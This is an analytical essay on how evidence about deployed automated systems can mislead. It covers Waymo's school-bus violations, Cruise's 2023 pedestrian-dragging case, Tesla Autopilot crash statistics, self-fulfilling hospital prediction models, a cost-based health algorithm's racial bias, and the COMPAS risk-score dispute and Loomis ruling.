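Even after the release, the crash rate would have given little sign of the illegal passes. Most cars ran the new software for about nine weeks, from mid-September until Waymo replaced it in November. At the pace NHTSA gave, that is roughly 18 million miles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from that period, or one per 1.5 million miles, and of no collisions. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. Waymo's safety chief said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses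 than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems in December. But on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, this time partly because of a person's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, reports that the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

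Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and the Waymo car was the only one of them that investigators identified as automated. A comparison with human drivers might therefore look favourable even in this case, but it would not explain why the worker gave the wrong answer. The reason could have been the camera view, the wording of the question, time pressure or carelessness. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

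NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If many of them resemble the one in January, correcting the August fault could not have prevented them. They may also have come from software faults that Waymo missed.

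Crash statistics can give too little weight to illegal passes with children at the kerb, because a pass counts only if the car hits somebody. By contrast, the crash rate includes a collision from January 2026 even if no driver could have avoided it. A Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car, and NHTSA (2026) records that the child had minor injuries.

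### Cruise's collision and the video

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had much less evidence. The company said that its collision of 2 October 2023 was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in more than five million miles. Even if that is right, five million miles without such an injury is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 per million miles, by the 3/n rule. The label for this evidence is "vendor's claim only".

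That evening in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) later released two reviews it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent, which reconstructed the collision from the car's data.

1. The Cruise car was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but its software did not consider that they might collide.
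2. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact and was travelling at 18.6 mph when it struck her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.
3. The car came to a stop, but the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision it was programmed to pull over, whereas the correct response was an emergency stop.
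4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. An error in its map hid this, so it set off to find a place to stop.
5. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The first impact was probably unavoidable, but errors in the driving system caused the dragging, and a more accurate system would have prevented it. Cruise recalled its software the following month.

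The company's conduct was a separate failure that better software would not have corrected. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff then met several government agencies and, according to Quinn Emanuel, played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed it. They did not mention the dragging aloud because they expected the video to prompt questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

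Cruise's executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. Journalists saw a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise did not correct its public account after learning more. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved a second time. Quinn Emanuel attributed the suspension to Cruise's own conduct.

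Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to mislead the regulators, but that finding has limits. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the officials, and a forensic search could not establish which video the department had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report contains almost nothing about the two companies' dealings with each other. The main facts are still reliable because they embarrass the client that paid for the review.

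### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Tesla has long published the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot in use, which it claims is much higher than the average for American drivers in general.

The comparison is flawed because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose that people crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 400,000 miles in towns, and that Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. Drivers who split their miles equally between the two have six crashes in 4 million miles. If 95% of Autopilot's miles are on motorways, its users have 2.4 crashes over the same distance, so Autopilot seems 2.5 times as safe as ordinary driving.

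The figure also measures how the driver and the system perform together, since an alert driver can correct the system before it hits anything. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined what happened when drivers were not alert. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

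| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and the driver's foreseeable misuse of the system apparently contributed to these. NHTSA found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did enough of the driving to inspire confidence, but checked the driver's attention only weakly. That combination predictably leads to automation bias. The agency concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

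These numbers show that many of the crashes were avoidable, which an average number of miles between crashes cannot show. They do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because the investigation did not divide the crashes by miles driven.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 later crashes of the same types, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that investigators covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

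By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage does not measure whether the cars' drivers now watch the road.

### Fewer crashes and new kinds of failure

Supporters of driverless cars can accept the facts of these cases and still argue for more driverless cars. If human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and Waymo's cars injure 20, the new failures would have to injure more than 80 others before the public was worse off. A blocked ambulance can lead to a death, but one 40-minute delay does little harm compared with the injuries that an 80% reduction would prevent over the 170 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. Banning the cars because of the power cut would therefore probably lead to more injuries.

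This argument is a convincing reason to prefer Waymo's cars to human drivers in the cities where researchers have compared them. It doesn't support Tesla's cars, because Tesla's comparison is unsound, and it would not have supported Cruise's in 2023, when five million miles were too few to establish much. It also doesn't justify leaving the new failures unfixed. San Francisco could have kept nearly all of the safety benefit by having the same cars with more remote workers, or with a rule that suspended the service sooner.

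The average also comes almost entirely from days when the city was working normally. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and overload the phone network at the same time, just when ambulances most need clear streets. According to reports in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If the fleet and the remote staff in the invented example both grew fivefold within one city, the typical wait in the middle row would still be seven minutes, but about 670 cars would be stopped in the streets instead of 133.

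## When using a prediction changes the outcome

Waymo's crash record became weaker evidence of safety whenever the company changed its software. A hospital's prediction model can go out of date without any change to its software, because doctors act on the predictions and so change what happens to patients. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall, staff may prevent the fall by giving fluids in time, which makes the prediction wrong. Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true, as when doctors withhold treatment because a model gives a patient little chance of survival, and the patient becomes more likely to die.

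Researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model, and writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases after a model with parameters θ is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes self-defeating predictions from self-fulfilling ones. For example, a warning that a patient will be readmitted may be self-defeating, because the hospital can act on it and prevent the readmission. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because the predicted risk of default is high, the prediction may be self-fulfilling, since the higher rate can make default more likely.

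### Withholding treatment from the wrong patients

Self-fulfilling predictions are especially dangerous because they can make a harmful model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in a deliberately simple setting:

- Patients differ in one feature with two values, such as a slow-growing or a fast-growing tumour. Doctors either treat a patient or don't, and the outcome either happens or doesn't.
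- Under the old policy, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- A model f, fitted to records from that time, estimates the probability of the outcome from the feature. Under the new policy, doctors treat a patient only if f is above a threshold λ.
- The new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same.

A model used with a given threshold is self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. It is harmful if any group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

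One example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

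Suppose 1,000 patients are split evenly between the two kinds of tumour. Of the patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive six months if they have radiotherapy and 30% if they don't. Doctors used to treat everyone, so the model learned to predict survival rates of 70% and 50%. If doctors now treat only patients whose predicted survival rate is above 60%, only the slow group gets radiotherapy.

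| | Slow tumours (500 patients) | Fast tumours (500 patients) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors when doctors treated everyone | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Survivors under the new policy | 350 | 150 | 500 |

The policy causes 100 deaths within six months. A model with only two possible scores has an AUC equal to the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as an earlier version of the paper (2023) shows. Here the sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and the specificity is the share of the dead who had fast ones.

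Before: ½ × 350/600 + ½ × 250/400 = 0.60

After: ½ × 350/500 + ½ × 350/500 = 0.70

The model always ranked the fast group lower, and withdrawing treatment made that group's outcomes worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better on the ward than in development.

### When a higher AUC is a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when the outcome is survival and the treatment never lowers it in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the new policy withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so a model that does very well in validation can still be self-fulfilling and harmful.

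Doctors more often use predictions to treat people at high risk, and when the treatment works, it can make the model look worse. For example, among 1,000 untreated people, half might have a 30% risk of a heart attack and half a 10% risk. If doctors give the high-risk half a drug that halves their risk, heart attacks fall from 200 to 125, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its low AUC, heart attacks would rise again.

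The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on who gets the treatment now and who got it before. In this setting only one group's outcomes change, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
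| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this table only to judge past deployments that nobody had evaluated properly. They also calculated results for many combinations of invented treatment effects, and found that harmful models could have a stable or rising AUC even when the effects were not extreme. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

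### Calibration before and after

A check on calibration would have caught something in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 30% now survive. For each group,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment,

where the change in treatment is +1 if the group gains the treatment, −1 if it loses it and 0 if nothing changes. For fast tumours this gives −1 × 20 points = −20 points. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the left side must be zero for both groups. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome in that group.

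A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion that such a model is useless is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow group, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them.

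Sicker patients or a change in how the hospital records deaths could also produce the 20-point gap, so the gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Hospitals check calibration much less often than discrimination, and when they find a gap, they often update the model.

### Retraining on altered data

Suppose the hospital retrains its radiotherapy model on the new records. The new version predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. It is perfectly calibrated on those records and has an AUC of 0.70. With the threshold still at 60%, doctors treat the same patients as before, so next year's records will match the predictions again. The model is now accurate on the data that its use produces, and the survival rates it predicts already include the 100 extra deaths.

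Nobody could find the mistake from the new records alone, because none of the patients with fast-growing tumours in those records had radiotherapy. Somebody would have to compare the new records with the old ones.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a model helps decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, so they don't get ECMO and die. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO technology meanwhile improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would have no way of noticing.

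Statisticians have begun to extend formal guarantees to data that a model changes. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts a decision threshold step by step to keep a chosen risk below a limit, even though each new threshold changes the data. Whether this protects patients depends on what the designer counts as risk. If risk means the share of survival predictions that are wrong, the radiotherapy policy looks like an improvement, because that share falls from 40% to 30%.

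Retraining can also damage a helpful model. In a simulation using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90% (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, 2023).

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint, describes a test in which researchers divided patient records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated using it in the next. For a chosen share of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if the alert had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records. Because these included patients with all the signs of imminent death who were recorded as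 survivors, the retrained model associated those signs with a lower risk of death.

When only 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, specificity in the Boston data fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, that drop in specificity would raise the number of false alarms from 504 to 657, while the number of correct alerts would stay at 90.

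That effect is surprisingly large for so few altered outcomes, and some of it may come from neglect. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model had rated as safe, and that 1% of those patients died as a result. Such deaths are hard to predict, so keeping sensitivity at 90% requires a lower threshold, which reduces specificity. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does damage even without neglect. Specificity also fluctuated a lot between periods. The average loss across all retrainings was 20% when 5% of correct alerts saved a patient and 31% when half of them did.

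Using one model can also make the data less useful for training another. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury. In a simulation where a model helped doctors prevent half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. A new model for predicting death, trained on the remaining data, lost about 15% of its specificity. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only the AUC might have missed the problem.

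Removing patients from the training data if a prediction had changed their care helped only partly, as did marking them for the model. Both repairs require a hospital to record which predictions staff acted on. Never updating a model does not solve the problem either, because patients and treatments also change for other reasons. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that predictive models need regular maintenance, but that the findings do not make them unreliable.

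### What hospitals have observed

There seems to be no well-documented case of a hospital AI model that kept a good AUC while its use deprived patients of an effective treatment. This is only weakly reassuring, because such a model would pass the usual checks, and hospitals rarely record which decisions a prediction influenced.

The closest observed case involves a bedside points score, not AI. Doctors use the ICH score to estimate the chance that a patient with bleeding in the brain will die within 30 days. If they or the family expect death, they may limit treatment, and the patient then dies. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients at five hospitals who had no do-not-resuscitate order in the first five days. According to a summary by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, 20.2% died within 30 days,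 "29.8% less" than the score predicted. That probably means percentage points, in which case the score had predicted about 50%.

The gap is large, but the patients were not a random sample. Of 417 patients with similarly reduced consciousness, 148 had a do-not-resuscitate order before day five, and doctors and families may have chosen those orders for the patients with the worst prospects. Care may also have improved since researchers published the score in 2001. The prior evidence was a measured criterion, because several studies had tested the score on new patients. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* nevertheless advises doctors against treating the score as a reliable predictor of 30-day mortality when they counsel families, partly because of the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The recommendation is weak and rests on very low-quality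 evidence.

SPARRA, a model used in Scotland, predicts emergency hospital admissions, and family doctors can see its scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the problem that version 4 had to learn from data that version 3 may have altered, because doctors could already act on version 3's scores. If they prevented some admissions, those patients would appear in the data to be at lower risk than they would be without that help.

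A model's predictions can mislead people who use them to choose a treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm from the 1990s that was meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Sending them home based on that prediction would have deprived them of that treatment.

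QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a subtler version of this fault. Its developers did not account for people in their data who started statins later. The score can therefore understate a person's risk without statins, because similar people in the data took them. Neither example shows whether any patients were harmed.

A low AUC after deployment could also mean that a model is helping, because clinicians act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this possibility for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. But before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model ranked patients by risk only about as well as chance, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it provided little early warning.

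*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes OP-AB, a direct test of whether predictions affect outcomes. The test intervenes on a fixed number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. A hospital would have to repeat it from time to time, since staff may start or stop acting on the predictions.

### How far the theorems reach

Real models use dozens of inputs, and real doctors don't follow a threshold exactly. When doctors depart from it, they reduce the harm but don't expose it. If doctors in the radiotherapy example overruled the policy for half of the patients with fast tumours, there would be 50 extra deaths instead of 100, but the AUC would still rise, from 0.60 to 0.65.

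The harm can be harder to detect when patients differ in more than one feature. Suppose the fast group contains two equally common kinds of tumour that the model can't tell apart. Without radiotherapy, survival falls from 60% to 40% for one kind and rises from 40% to 60% for the other. The group's average stays at 50%, so calibration and AUC don't change, even though a quarter of all patients are now 20 percentage points less likely to survive. The calibration theorem rules this out only because it assumes that patients differ in a single feature.

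A more serious objection is that doctors would rarely withhold an effective treatment from the patients who need it most. When they treat high-risk patients, AUC falls under the theorems, and the danger is that a hospital abandons a good model. Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies mostly require a treatment that is scarce or burdensome. But such treatments exist. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer whose stated purpose is to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

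Many uses of prediction carry little of this risk. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a model used only to estimate how common an event will be may not need any causal analysis. The problem arises when the prediction influences treatment early enough for the treatment to change the outcome.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The radiotherapy model estimated how long patients would live under the old policy, but the hospital needed to know how much longer they would live with radiotherapy than without it. The alternative, which statisticians call prediction under intervention, gives a separate estimate for each treatment option.

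| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Fast tumours | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

A doctor who saw these figures would treat the fast group. But the hospital could not have calculated them from its own records, because it had given every patient radiotherapy and so had never observed survival without it. It would have needed a trial, or data from hospitals that did not treat everyone.

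Even when the records include both treated and untreated patients, a developer can't simply add treatment to the model as another input. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, but stopping the medication would not make her safer. The prediction is higher with medication because people who take it tend to have had high blood pressure before, which raises their risk, and the model has no entry for that history.

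Correcting for such differences requires data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and nobody can be sure of having it all. Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors later treat, and participants may stop taking the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore ask developers to at least state which treatments a prediction assumes, so that doctors don't mistake "low risk under the usual care" for "low risk without care".

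The most direct test is a trial of the policy. A hospital group can randomly choose which doctors or wards get the model, then compare outcomes for all patients in both groups. This works even if nobody understands how the predictions influence decisions. Such a trial would have revealed the harm from the radiotherapy policy fairly quickly. If patients were randomised individually, about 385 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50%. Randomising by ward requires more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

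Most real effects are much smaller. In San Diego, COMPOSER was estimated to reduce mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 4,100 patients in each group, several times the 1,152 the hospitals treated during that study. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial can take years, and that patients and treatments change in that time and the model may need retraining. The result would then apply to a version the hospital no longer uses.

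## When a valid score is used for a different decision

The hospital in the radiotherapy example predicted survival when it needed to predict the benefit of treatment. A calibration result applies only to the quantity a model predicts. If people use that prediction in place of a different quantity, they can make bad decisions even when the prediction is accurate. American hospitals and courts have made this substitution with real scores, and a lawsuit accuses an insurer of doing the same.

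### A cost forecast read as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

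The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs the following year. The hospital treated a high score as a sign of great need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was a well-calibrated forecast of costs for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more active chronic conditions (4.8 versus 3.8). They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

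The two results are compatible because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference is $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons, such as transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per condition on one group and $1,600 on another. A correct forecast of $8,000 then means four conditions for a patient in the first group and five for a patient in the second. A better cost model would not close this gap, because the gap comes from the difference in spending.

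The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. That evaluation could not have revealed the problem because it did not compare the scores with patients' health.

### Three models with different targets

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many sicker Black patients had failed to qualify by simulating replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

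A hospital could probably not achieve a change that large, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. A second experiment is more realistic. The researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they learned to predict. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in data the models had not seen.

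| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict each outcome reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A buyer who compared the models by how accurately they predict costs, the usual standard, would choose the model in the first row.

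Doctors had some chance to correct the score, since the hospital asked them to consider patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

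The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting costs made some sense because the programme aimed partly to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, but they also note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. Illness is also an imperfect target. The hospital wanted to find the patients the programme would help most and assumed they were those with the greatest needs, but some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

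### Two correct claims about COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe (now equivant), scores people accused or convicted of crimes on their risk of reoffending, from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion.

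Each side could use figures calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica treated every score above 4 as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, of those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
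| Rated low risk, of those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe relied on the second row. A "higher risk" rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that the individual scores were also approximately calibrated in both. ProPublica relied on the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been rated "higher risk" as White defendants who did not reoffend.

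An invented example shows how a perfectly calibrated tool can produce this pattern. Groups A and B each have 900 people, and 50% of group A reoffend, compared with 40% of group B. The tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 30%. In both groups, exactly 60% of the people with the higher score reoffend, as do exactly 30% of those with the lower score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 600, of whom 360 reoffend | 300, of whom 180 reoffend |
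| People with a score of 30% | 300, of whom 90 reoffend | 600, of whom 180 reoffend |
| High score, of those who do not reoffend | 240 of 450 (53%) | 120 of 540 (22%) |
| Low score, of those who reoffend | 90 of 450 (20%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |

More people in group A reoffend, so a calibrated tool has to give more of them the high score. Four in ten people with a high score do not reoffend, so group A has more false alarms. Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, and a larger share of them therefore get the high score.

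Chouldechova expresses this as a formula. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it rates low. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, and these fall on the 1 − p who do not reoffend, so

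FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV (below 100%) but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
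- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The theorem also applies to scores calculated by hand, so improving the software would not have ended the dispute unless its predictions became nearly perfect.

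### Whether a high score helps or harms

The theorems do not show which condition matters most. Chouldechova argues that the effect of unequal error rates depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a "higher risk" rating adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of 5.4 extra months, compared with 2.8 for White defendants. If the same scores, with the same calibration, are instead used to give higher-risk defendants places in a drug treatment programme, the reoffenders with low scores lose out. This group includes 48% of White reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders.

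Calibration also does not rule out deliberate discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a lending example. Black and White applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. A lender that scores applicants only by their neighbourhood's average risk has calibrated scores for both groups, but it will turn away reliable Black borrowers whom it could have identified from their own records.

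The COMPAS figures have another weakness, similar to that of the hospital's cost score. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested or charged again, but many crimes lead to neither. If police watch one group more closely, its members will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, so a score can be calibrated for arrests without being calibrated for crimes.

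The earlier evidence for COMPAS came from comparing its scores with a measured outcome, and its accuracy was modest. Northpointe's own study found 68% accuracy in ranking people, below the 70% it describes as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. ProPublica measured 66% with the ten-point score. The tool's forecasts of violence were worse, since only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so within two years.

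### From treatment plans to prison sentences

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012 and attached its scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing.

In February 2013 Paul Zilly appeared in court in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, and according to ProPublica, Judge James Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

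Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had created the score, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, although he had gradually become more open to its use in court. He disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut the sentence to 18 months and said that, without COMPAS, he would probably have given that sentence originally.

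Decision-makers rarely estimate how much a score changed their decision, but Babler did, and by his own account it added six months to Zilly's sentence. The 18 months he said he would have given without COMPAS is still longer than the year the prosecutor had wanted, so the score does not explain the whole difference from the plea deal. A more accurate score would not have settled whether Zilly deserved more time for stealing a lawnmower. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child daily for a year could come out as low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk.

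### The Loomis ruling

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in principle. Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report to the judge included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

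In Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating the right to due process, but only within limits:

- The score may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
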